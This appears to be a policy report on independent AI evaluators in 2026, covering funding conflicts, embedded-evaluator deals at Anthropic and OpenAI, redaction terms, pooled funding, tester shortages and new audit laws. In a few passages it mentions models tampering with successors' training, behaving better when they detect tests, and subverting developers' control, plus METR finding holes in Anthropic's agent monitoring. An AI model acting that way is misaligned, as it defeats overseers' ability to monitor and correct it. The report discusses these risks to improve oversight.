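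Developers put up prize money for Gray Swan's contests and pay the company for private testing. Gray Swan also sells filters that protect AI systems. One of its co-founders, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, joined OpenAI's board in August 2024, and the company later tested GPT-6 Astra for OpenAI. Readers of the results should know about this tie, although it does not show that anything was wrong with the tests.

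Faculty, a British AI company, helped Anthropic build computational biology tests before Accenture announced in January 2026 that it would buy the firm. Deloitte had already bought Gryphon Scientific in a similar deal. Both sales gave a small team a rich owner that earns most of its money from other work.

Developers also fund new tests. PYMNTS's *AI Evaluation Initiative Could Boost Commercial Adoption* reported on an Anthropic program that pays outside organizations to develop them. This funding helps because good tests are expensive to build and earn their makers little. It also gives the developer some influence over which abilities anyone can measure.

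### How money could bend a result

There is no well-documented public case of a specialist tester changing a finding to keep a customer. This is only weak evidence that it never happens, because confidentiality agreements cover most of the work and a tester under pressure would more likely soften the wording of a report than falsify a score.

The most obvious pressure on a testing firm is its need for repeat business. Suppose a firm gets a third of its revenue from each of three developers. Both sides know, without discussing it, that if one developer leaves after a critical report, the firm may have to dismiss a third of its staff, while the developer only has to hire another tester.

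A tester that sells other products to the same client has more at stake. A security firm might understate a model's risks to protect a larger consulting contract, or exaggerate them to sell more protection. Irregular has worked with Anthropic on protecting model weights, Gray Swan sells filters, and Apollo Research advertises a product called Watcher on the same website as its evaluations. None of this shows that their results are wrong.

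Donors probably influence what testers study more than what they find. METR's donors fund an organization whose stated mission starts from the possibility that humanity loses control of AI, so it would be odd for METR to spend its time on chemical weapons. A donor who is very worried about AI may also prefer alarming results, whereas most developers would want reassuring ones.

One remedy is to mix funders with opposite interests, as the 2025 laboratory trial with novices did. Its funders were the Frontier Model Forum, whose members would benefit from a reassuring answer, and Sentinel Bio, whose donors worry about pandemics. The researchers had also registered their main measure in advance, so neither funder could easily have influenced the result afterwards.

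The documented effects come from developers' control over access and publication. For example, OpenAI had the right to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol, even though METR takes no company money. Refusing payment gives a tester one less reason to please a developer, but the tester still needs the developer to grant access for future tests.

### The Accenture agreement

On September 18, 2026, Anthropic announced that Accenture, one of the world's largest consulting firms, would place evaluators inside Anthropic. According to *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Faculty will lead the work, which includes evaluating and red-teaming models, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards.

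Embedded evaluators have access comparable to an employee's, so they can observe a model during training, follow decisions about its release, talk to staff, check whether the company keeps its safety commitments and report incidents. Anthropic remains responsible for the safety of its models.

Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in building this capacity over five years. An expectation is weaker than a binding commitment, and "building capacity" could cover much more than fees for evaluating Claude. Spread evenly, $1 billion would be $200 million a year from each company, 40 times the $5 million METR wanted for one of its main lines of work.

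Anthropic will pay for the work directly. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that the company would prefer pooled or government funding and says it is paying because neither exists yet. Anthropic also acknowledges that there are no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report their findings. These admissions are unusually frank for a partnership announcement, but they do not remove the conflict of interest.

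The direct payment may not be the largest part of it. Accenture had revenue of about $70 billion in its 2025 financial year, so even if it received the whole $200 million a year, that would be roughly 0.3% of its income. It would hardly risk its reputation for this alone. But Accenture's other business with Anthropic also depends on customers trusting Claude:

- Accenture uses Claude itself. In December 2025 the two companies agreed to train about 30,000 Accenture professionals, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the rollout of its coding tool there "our largest ever deployment", according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and Accenture Team to Help Businesses Deploy AI*.
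- Accenture sells services based on Claude. Under the same partnership, Anthropic made Accenture a premier partner for AI coding, with a joint offering for companies' chief information officers.
- Accenture also markets Cyber.AI, a security platform that it launched with Anthropic. If Faculty found that Claude was easy to turn against its users, Accenture would have to explain this to its own customers.

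Accenture also has ties to Anthropic's competitors. It announced a similar deal with OpenAI eight days before the December agreement, TechInformed reported. In May 2026, Anthropic launched a services company with Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman and Goldman Sachs, backed by about $1.5 billion. Fortune (2026) described the new company as a direct competitor to the large consulting firms.

Accenture is Anthropic's customer, reseller, evaluator and competitor. Readers could see a favorable report as help for a partner or a harsh one as an attack on a rival. The AI Evaluator Forum's conflict-of-interest rules for embedded evaluators would apparently exclude Accenture.

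There is still a reasonable case for choosing it. Accenture, like Deloitte, is big enough to survive losing any one client, and Faculty's staff have experience testing models. A sensible compromise would be to keep Faculty's evaluators and their bonuses separate from the teams that sell Claude, and to publish the rules for that separation.

### Who else is inside

Anthropic had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. On October 15, it said it had begun giving a team from METR employee-like access. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on equipment the company supplies, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators and mentions early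 discussions with several other organizations, including Hugging Face.

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on November 16. Together with two earlier trials, the arrangements so far are:

| Date in 2026 | Developer | Evaluator | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Anthropic | METR | One person spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal agents |
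| July and August | OpenAI | METR and Redwood Research | Six days on site, investigating the Hugging Face incident |
| September 18 | Anthropic | Accenture, through Faculty | Agreement announced |
| October 15 | Anthropic | METR | Work with employee-like access announced |
| November 16 | OpenAI | Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce | Agreements for a first phase |

SecureBio is the only biosecurity specialist among these groups, which do not include Irregular or Gray Swan. The first embedded evaluators will therefore mostly study whether a developer can control its own models, and much less whether other people could misuse them.

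Anthropic's October post lists what the company wants from evaluators, including expertise and independence. Anthropic says they should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets these conditions fairly well, except that it receives free model access. Accenture probably doesn't depend on Anthropic financially, but tens of thousands of its developers were due to use Claude Code, which makes operational independence harder to claim.

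### The case for letting evaluators in

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version of a model shortly before release misses too much. Some of the worst dangers may arise long before release, while the developer is using the model internally. For example, a model might tamper with the training of its successor.

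The second argument is that safety depends on the company as well as the model. A tester who can only send questions to a server cannot find out whether the developer's monitors cover every agent or whether anyone reads the alerts. The third is that models increasingly recognize tests, and a model that knows it is being watched may behave better than usual. Evaluators who can read records of ordinary internal use can see how the model behaves outside tests.

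Apollo's best example is the Hugging Face incident, which happened during an internal test. An outside test of the finished product would have come too late to prevent it.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* adds evidence from METR's March trial, in which one person found several previously unknown vulnerabilities in Anthropic's monitoring in only three weeks. The trial also illustrates how someone inside can follow up a surprise by asking the engineer who built the system. Embedding can also improve security, because the evaluator works on the developer's premises and sensitive files don't have to leave.

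Inspectors commonly work on site at nuclear plants, banks, slaughterhouses and drug factories. Most of them have legal authority to be there, but embedded AI evaluators have only the developer's invitation.

*Embedded Assessments* recommends giving evaluators continuous access on the same terms as the developer's own risk assessors or senior alignment researchers. Evaluators would publish detailed reports at least every quarter. The developer could redact sensitive information but not unwelcome findings, and it would have to publish a plan for responding. Serious unresolved problems would go to the board or a similar oversight body.

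Apollo Research also thinks outsiders can pool expertise that no developer has much commercial reason to build. In its account of training-run reviews, it suggests that one group could study how scheming emerges in models at several companies, then report its conclusion without revealing their secrets. This works only if many developers take part. Apollo has an interest in the answer because it would get some of the work, but the argument can still be judged on its merits.

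Embedding evaluators inside a developer helps less with the misuse tests in which SecureBio and Irregular specialize, because a virologist can question a model from anywhere. It still helps, since only someone inside could easily check whether the developer had run a test five times and published the best result, or whether the filters in the test matched those in the product.

### What the first agreements allow

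The terms already mattered in the first months. During the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material to review that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

METR had deeper access for its study of how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. It could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and used that right to remove most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses this at the start. METR also had the right to say whether its findings depended on redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

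Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. This is plausible, because a study of how a company does its research contains many trade secrets. A report on whether a model helps with virology would probably need fewer cuts. The cuts still matter because readers can't interpret evidence they can't see. Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and the researchers on both sides were very uncertain how to read it.

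This outcome is the best-documented effect of a developer's terms on an embedded evaluation. Payment from Anthropic does not explain it, because METR does not take such payments, and a different source of funding would not have changed it.

OpenAI's agreements limit access differently. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working inside OpenAI for four months under "scoped rules of access". They will examine whether training rewards models for subverting their developers' control, whether tests can provoke this, whether it happens during internal use, and whether anyone would notice the reasoning behind it. Apollo may explain publicly what limited its work.

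OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. The confirmation rule protects OpenAI from an employee's careless remark, but makes it difficult for Apollo to use staff as sources about the company's mistakes.

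Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors and the investigations, but argues that the agreements fall well short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on September 12. METR, for instance, can set its own priorities, but its first phase is limited to OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run and an agreed set of resources, whereas an employee in a similar job could presumably look at the next run too.

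Mowshowitz also thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. Goodfire will use its own software to study the internals of OpenAI's models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some findings. He cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned the idea down. The chance of a takeover on that scale would be a far stronger incentive than any testing fee, and standards that cover only current payments would not address it.

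### Are the evaluators independent at all?

Some critics of the arrangement think better contracts would not fix the main problem, which is that evaluators give developers credibility and get very little power in return. The developer decides who comes in, what they see, how long they stay and which evidence they may publish. It can tell the public that independent experts have examined its work, but if it dislikes their report, nobody can make it change the model or delay the launch.

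The critics also object to who bears the burden of proof. They argue that if experts cannot agree whether a technology might cause a catastrophe, the company should have to show that it is safe. With evaluations, development instead continues unless an outsider with limited time can demonstrate a danger. People may then take a test that finds nothing as reassurance, even though the test could not have proved safety.

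People also move between evaluators and developers. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, previously worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, and many evaluators have friends at the companies they assess or will later work there. An honest evaluator can still share a developer's assumptions about which risks are serious.

In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) fear that embedding evaluators in AI companies will normalize evaluation on the companies' terms and narrow its purpose to what developers want to know. Businesses that use AI to screen job applicants, for example, need evidence about that use, which a team studying training runs in San Francisco will not provide.

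The critics are right that evaluators have little power. None in the table can stop a release, and Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) itself warns that the arrangement may achieve little if developers give the findings little weight in their decisions. The critics are less convincing when they call the work useless or harmful. In its March trial, METR found vulnerabilities that Anthropic had missed, and compulsory inspections will be easier to require if trained inspectors already exist. Disclosure and waiting periods can address much of the concern about staff who move between evaluators and developers.

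The worry about false reassurance is harder to answer, and it depends on how developers describe the work. A developer could truthfully say "METR has assessed our company" even if METR had spent a month on one question and the developer had removed most of METR's key evidence.

### A pooled fund

Kalkar and colleagues want to separate who pays for an evaluation from who carries it out. They ask how evaluators can be financially independent of the companies they examine without burdening taxpayers. The companies would therefore be the main source of money, but a pooled fund would collect it, decide how to divide it, select qualified evaluators and pay them.

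Suppose five developers each pay $40 million a year into a fund, which assigns one evaluator to each developer and pays the evaluator a fixed fee. An evaluator that criticizes its developer still gets paid. The developer cannot recover its contribution or replace the evaluator with a friendlier one, so it no longer has financial leverage over that evaluator.

There is good evidence from environmental auditing that this can work. In an experiment published in 2013, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues studied auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the usual system, factories chose and paid their own auditors, who systematically reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was often higher. The researchers assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and had others recheck some of their measurements. These auditors reported much more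 truthfully, and the factories then polluted less.

The comparison has limits. The researchers changed several things at once, so their results don't show the effect of the pooled payment alone. They could also check an auditor by measuring the same chimney again, but a judgement that a model gives experts "meaningful" help with virology is hard to recheck.

A pooled fund for AI would also have to deal with some problems that the Gujarat scheme did not:

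- **Leaving:** Contributions to a voluntary fund can stop. If one of five equal contributors withdraws, the fund loses 20% of its income, so the largest developers keep some of their influence unless a law or a long contract binds them.
- **Choosing evaluators:** Random assignment works when there are many qualified auditors. If only two groups can run a serious virology assessment, a lottery between them changes little.
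- **Control of the fund:** Whoever selects the evaluators gains a great deal of power. Developers could try to fill the board with allies, and so could campaigners who already know what they want the tests to find.
- **Scope:** Kalkar and colleagues want independent verification to cover everyday uses of AI as well as catastrophic risks. A finding would apply only to a particular version and use, so an updated model would need another review. Even $200 million a year might not go far.

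Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that much of the structure and knowledge needed does not exist yet, and that standards and accreditation are at an early stage. All four are affiliated with the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, so they may have a professional interest in how such a system develops. Their main point about separating payment from evaluation is still sound.

The fund's biggest weakness is that it controls money but not access. Even if it paid for METR's next study in full, Anthropic could still remove the most informative evidence. Developers would also have to give up some control over access and publication, for example by promising several years of access to whichever qualified evaluator the fund selects.

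Before a full system exists, Anthropic could put part of its expected $1 billion into an irrevocable trust and let trustees with no stake in any developer choose who evaluates Claude. Accenture could still apply for the work.

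## Testing capacity against model releases and new laws, 2026–2028

A pooled fund is limited by the supply of evaluators, and very few specialist organizations have examined frontier models before release. At least four still do: SecureBio for biology, Irregular for hacking, and Gray Swan and FAR.AI for safeguards. Frontier Design Group and 10a Labs may also qualify, but it isn't clear whether the models they worked with were still unreleased. Haize Labs stopped when its new owner moved the team to other work. No named firm is known to do this for chemistry, where developers mostly ask individual chemists.

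Staff numbers are largely guesswork. SecureBio had three scientists question GPT-5.5, while METR and Apollo Research each put six people inside a single developer. If each of the four specialists has 5 to 10 people who can test a frontier model, there are 20 to 40 in all. Working 45 weeks a year, they could supply 900 to 1,800 person-weeks. But they must also build new tests, maintain old ones and write up results. If that takes half their time, 450 to 900 person-weeks remain for testing new models.

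### Releases in 2026

Leading developers released at least 13 major models between January and early December 2026. This total counts versions launched together as one and excludes smaller models and limited previews.

| Developer | Models | Minimum count |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6, 4.7, 4.8 and 5; Claude Fable and Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 | 7 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra | 4 |
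| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 |
| xAI | Grok 4.5 | 1 |

The counts for Google and xAI are probably too low, because outside testers have published less about those companies' models. Anthropic averaged a release about every seven weeks.

Few testing windows have published dates. The windows for GPT-5.5 (eight days) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (less than a week) were much shorter than the 20 business days that Charnock and colleagues recommend.

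### How much testing the releases need

A rough estimate of the yearly demand for testing is

developers × major releases per developer × fields of risk × person-weeks per test.

| Input | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | 4: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, which all used Irregular | 6: the same four, with xAI and Reflection AI |
| Releases per developer | 3: roughly the average in the table above | 7: Anthropic's count |
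| Fields | 3: biology with chemistry, hacking, safeguards | 4: chemistry separate |
| Person-weeks per test | 4: three people for the length of SecureBio's GPT-5.5 test, rounded up | 24: six people for 20 business days |
| **Yearly demand** | **144 person-weeks** | **4,032 person-weeks** |

The estimate assumes a particular set of developers and fields, and that everyone on a team works full time. The team size of six comes from METR's and Apollo's embedded work. Only one tester is allowed for per field, so a second opinion on every model would double the estimate.

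The length and staffing of each test affect the estimate most. Raising that one input to its high value increases the low case from 144 to 864 person-weeks, while raising the other three inputs together increases it only to 672.

There are probably enough specialists for small teams to run week-long tests. Month-long tests of 12 releases a year would take nearly all the specialists' time, even on the generous guess about staff numbers. In the high case, demand is roughly four to nine times the supply. That may still understate the work in a full audit, since Brundage and colleagues want auditors of the most advanced developers to examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions.

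Yearly totals also don't show when tests have to queue. A virologist can't do a hacker's work, and developers don't schedule launches around their testers. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, both released major models in November. Suppose 12 releases fall at random over a year and each needs a four-week test. Any other test has an 8/52 chance, or about 15%, of overlapping with a given one, so the chance that a given test overlaps with at least one of the other 11 is 1 − (44/52)^11, or about 84%. With one-week tests, it is about 35%. A field with only one qualified team would therefore have to rush or skip some tests, even if that team was idle for part of the year.

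### What the new laws require

Most of the new laws regulate testers or audit companies without requiring anyone to test a model:

| Measure | Date | Outside work required |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Published July 2025 | Tests of models with systemic risk, with exceptions, by developers that sign |
| White House SI Force | Deadline December 31, 2026 | Developers hire outside safety auditors |
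| Illinois SB 315 | Audits from January 1, 2028 | A yearly audit of compliance |
| California SB 813 | By January 1, 2028 | None; the state sets up a way to designate verification organizations |
| California AB 1405 | From January 1, 2029 | None; auditors must register to sell covered audits |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Passed May 2026 | None; a pilot with up to five verification organizations |

The European code comes closest to a general duty to bring in outside testers. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which the European Commission has been able to enforce against them since August 2026. But a developer can go without outside testers if its model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if it has searched for qualified testers and found none, so a shortage of testers weakens the rule.

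Illinois was the first US state to require independent audits of frontier developers. The law takes effect in January 2027 and the audits start a year later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). California and New York already required developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, but neither state makes them hire anyone to check (Cooley, 2026).

The audit concerns the company more than the model. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor determines whether a developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue has substantially complied with the law, and assesses its internal controls. The auditor doesn't have to test the model's knowledge of viruses. However, the developer must publish and follow a framework that describes how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. If it promises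 an outside virology test before every release, the auditor can check whether the tests took place. The auditor has fewer commitments to check when a developer promises little.

If five developers qualify and each audit takes 24 person-weeks, the Illinois law will add 120 person-weeks of work a year, less than the low estimate for testing new models. The law lets developers meet its requirements by following a federal rule with equivalent audits, if one comes into force and Illinois accepts it.

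California's two laws address the supply of testers. Under SB 813, a state agency will select and regulate independent verification organizations with proven expertise in assessing AI risks (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). Developers do not have to use them, and lawmakers dropped a provision that would have given developers of certified models some protection in court. Connecticut kept a milder incentive in its pilot, where verified companies can get "evidentiary support" in civil cases (Kalkar and colleagues). Virginia has only ordered a study, and Ohio has a bill for a voluntary license.

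The White House deadline is the most urgent item in the table, though it is not a law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported on December 4 that the SI Force, a White House body, had given frontier developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors. Developers with embedded evaluators may be able to count them as auditors. The others would have to hire from the same small pool of testers within weeks.

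Congress could add much more. Hashim and colleagues describe three bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department to run an evaluation program and block dangerous models:

- The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, so demand would rise with every release.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.
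- The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. The version introduced in July would have required an assessment every six months by licensed verification organizations, according to Kalkar and colleagues.

Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none had reached the House floor by mid-September, so none was yet law.

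Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) calls it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic's draft would let the government act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk. No score on a virology test could establish such a risk, so testers would have to produce far stronger evidence than they do now.

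### Whether small specialists could qualify

In Illinois, small specialists will probably work as subcontractors. The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have experience "employing or contracting with" experts in frontier-model safety. An accounting firm could therefore win the contract and hire SecureBio for the biology. SecureBio could bid directly, but it would also have to judge the developer's management and internal controls, which requires different expertise. The law allows ordinary payment for the audit but disqualifies an auditor if either side has a financial interest in the other.

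California has not yet set its criteria for verification organizations. The state's auditor registry could favor large firms. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) describes an exemption for licensed accountants from some reporting and independence rules, while other auditors must meet them all and pay a yearly fee. Whether a red-teaming contract will need a registered auditor depends on how the state applies the term "covered AI audit".

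AB 1405 also bars auditors from seeking or negotiating a job with a company while they are auditing it. This would prohibit job talks like those METR disclosed in its assessment of Anthropic, if that assessment counted as a covered audit. An earlier version banned auditors from working for the client for 12 months before or after an audit. Such a cooling-off period makes auditors more independent but removes people from a very small pool.

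Kalkar and colleagues make two suggestions that would help small specialists. Regulators would approve an organization for particular kinds of work, so a biology group would not have to prove it can also test models' hacking abilities. Where no single organization has all the necessary skills, several could work together under one that is responsible for the result. But Kalkar and colleagues would bar verification organizations from selling advice or fixes to the companies they evaluate. Gray Swan, for example, might have to choose between testing a developer's model and selling it filters.

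### Why the supply is hard to increase

A good biology tester has to understand both pathogens and language models. Only 9 to 13 people with both laboratory and programming experience completed each ABC-Bench task. Many people with these skills could earn more at an AI developer or a drug company.

Most people who know how frontier models behave learned this by working at a developer or alongside one. Kalkar and colleagues describe a small pool of such experts that overlaps heavily with developers' staff and the evaluators developers hire. When an experienced employee leaves a developer for a tester, the tester gains capacity but also a possible conflict of interest.

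Security rules slow the work too. Illinois lets developers restrict auditors' notes and require auditors to read sensitive documents on site. A tester who needs classified information about weapons also needs a government security clearance, which can take months to get and is usually closed to foreigners.

The cost of computing is a smaller obstacle, at least for a well-funded firm. If every attempt cost $50, as the UK institute's fastest attack with GPT-6.2 Astra did, ten attempts at each of Irregular's 226 FrontierCyber challenges would cost $113,000. Irregular could easily pay this, but it would be a noticeable expense for a small nonprofit. For many testers, the developer's cap on usage is probably a bigger problem than the price.

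Tests also become outdated, and their results can become outdated even sooner. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a model or its software can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks, so they want every report to list the conditions under which it stops being valid. A safeguard test's results, for instance, might lapse as soon as the developer changes a filter. This is sensible, but the repeat tests add to the demand for testing.

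New firms also face legal uncertainty, because nobody knows whether a court would hold a tester liable if a model passed its test and later caused harm. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* argues that this open-ended liability discourages people from entering the field and makes insurance hard to price. Fathom has a stake in the issue, since it sponsored SB 813 and hoped in 2025 to win a state designation itself, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. The problem is still real, because a small tester could lose everything in one lawsuit.

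### What could close the gap

Certification would help customers find competent testers. Shea Brown, who runs the AI assurance firm BABL AI, told Fathom that clients currently have no way to tell from outside whether a company can do the work. Kalkar and colleagues propose regular recertification and proficiency tests like those for forensic laboratories, with some tests hidden among an evaluator's ordinary cases. Hiding tests is a good idea because it shows how evaluators work when they don't think anyone is checking.

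But certification would not increase the number of virologists, and in the short run it could reduce the supply of testers if competent people wait for an exam or decide not to take it. No body exists yet to run one. A quicker solution is to pair a biologist with someone who knows language models, as Frontier Design Group did for Anthropic. Each test then needs more people, but they are much easier to find than people with both skills.

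Shared tools could reduce the time per test, which affects the estimate more than any other input. Testers who use the same software to run tests and report results do not have to rebuild it for every model, and readers can compare their scores more easily. There should still be several independent test environments, because a fault in Irregular's environment affected four developers at once.

AI agents could save even more time by running thousands of automated prompts overnight and sorting the transcripts for a person to read. If agents and shared tools cut a test from 24 person-weeks to eight, the high case would fall from 4,032 person-weeks to 1,344, which is still above the estimated supply. If testers also gave the full test to only three of each developer's seven yearly releases, and a short check to the rest, the full tests would take 576 person-weeks. Today's specialists could do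 that much work if the higher guess of their number is right.

Both savings are assumptions. When METR and Redwood Research used agents to analyse the Hugging Face incident, they found that the agents were often unreliable. An agent may also share the blind spots of the model it is testing, especially if the same developer trained both. For now, agents are best suited to repetitive work that a person can spot-check.

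Government institutes can get security clearances and deeper access to models, and they don't need repeat business. But they recruit from the same pool as private testers, so a new federal team of 30 evaluators could take most of its senior people from them and leave total capacity almost unchanged for a year or two.

Large consultancies such as Accenture can recruit and train on a much bigger scale, and they know how to run audits. They have fewer people who can tell whether a model's advice about a virus would work, so they will probably have to hire specialists or buy their firms, though buying a firm does not add to the supply of specialists at first.

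The Center for Democracy and Technology warned in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that a badly built assessment system could "do more to protect AI companies than people". Rushing to expand testing makes that more likely, because companies could meet a deadline with superficial audits and then cite them as proof of safety.

### The dispute over who should be trusted

By September 2026, developers, officials and campaigners were also arguing about which evaluators to trust. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reported that some White House officials and AI executives considered the existing groups too close to the leading companies. Critics had singled out people at METR.

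One complaint was about personal ties. A lead outside investigator of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee had also left to work at METR. METR replied that it takes no funding from frontier developers and that Christiano joined the board only after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials said that the research community has always been small, and that people who have worked at a developer are well suited to evaluating its models.

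Critics also objected to evaluators' links with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long worried about AI catastrophes. They suspected that evaluators with these views would exaggerate the dangers. This is nearly the opposite of the first complaint, since evaluators too friendly with OpenAI would be expected to play down the dangers.

The alternatives had larger problems. A White House official told Curi that the companies have the most expertise and should agree among themselves on what they want. That would leave testing to the companies, which have the most to gain from good results. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese developers review each other's models. This would greatly increase capacity, because developers employ most of the people who could do the work. But each reviewer would have a reason to find fault with a competitor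 and could learn its secrets. A former Trump adviser proposed the programmer John Carmack, but one person could hardly examine 13 models a year in four fields.

On September 16, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026) and other organizations asked the Senate for binding safety standards set by government, with mandatory, independent audits. FAR.AI, one of the signers, might gain work from such a law, so its support is not entirely disinterested. But a legal duty would also make testers less dependent on developers' invitations.

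By November, safety researchers were complaining that OpenAI gave its evaluators too little access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of OpenAI's four embedded assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

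Personal ties are fairly easy to manage. Kalkar and colleagues endorse a rule that nobody should evaluate a company in which they or their immediate family own shares. Christiano's case shows that this rule is too narrow, because a seat on a nonprofit's board is not a shareholding. The rule should also cover relatives' jobs and board seats. METR's reply about the timing applies only to the Hugging Face investigation, so METR would need a better answer if the same investigator now took part in its work inside OpenAI.

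Shared beliefs are harder to deal with, because an evaluator cannot set aside its own view of AI. Developers and regulators could choose evaluators who disagree about how dangerous AI is and ask them to agree, before a test, on what result would change their minds. The evaluators would then at least be arguing about the same evidence. But this requires two qualified teams in each field, and biology currently has only one with a clear public record of testing unreleased models.
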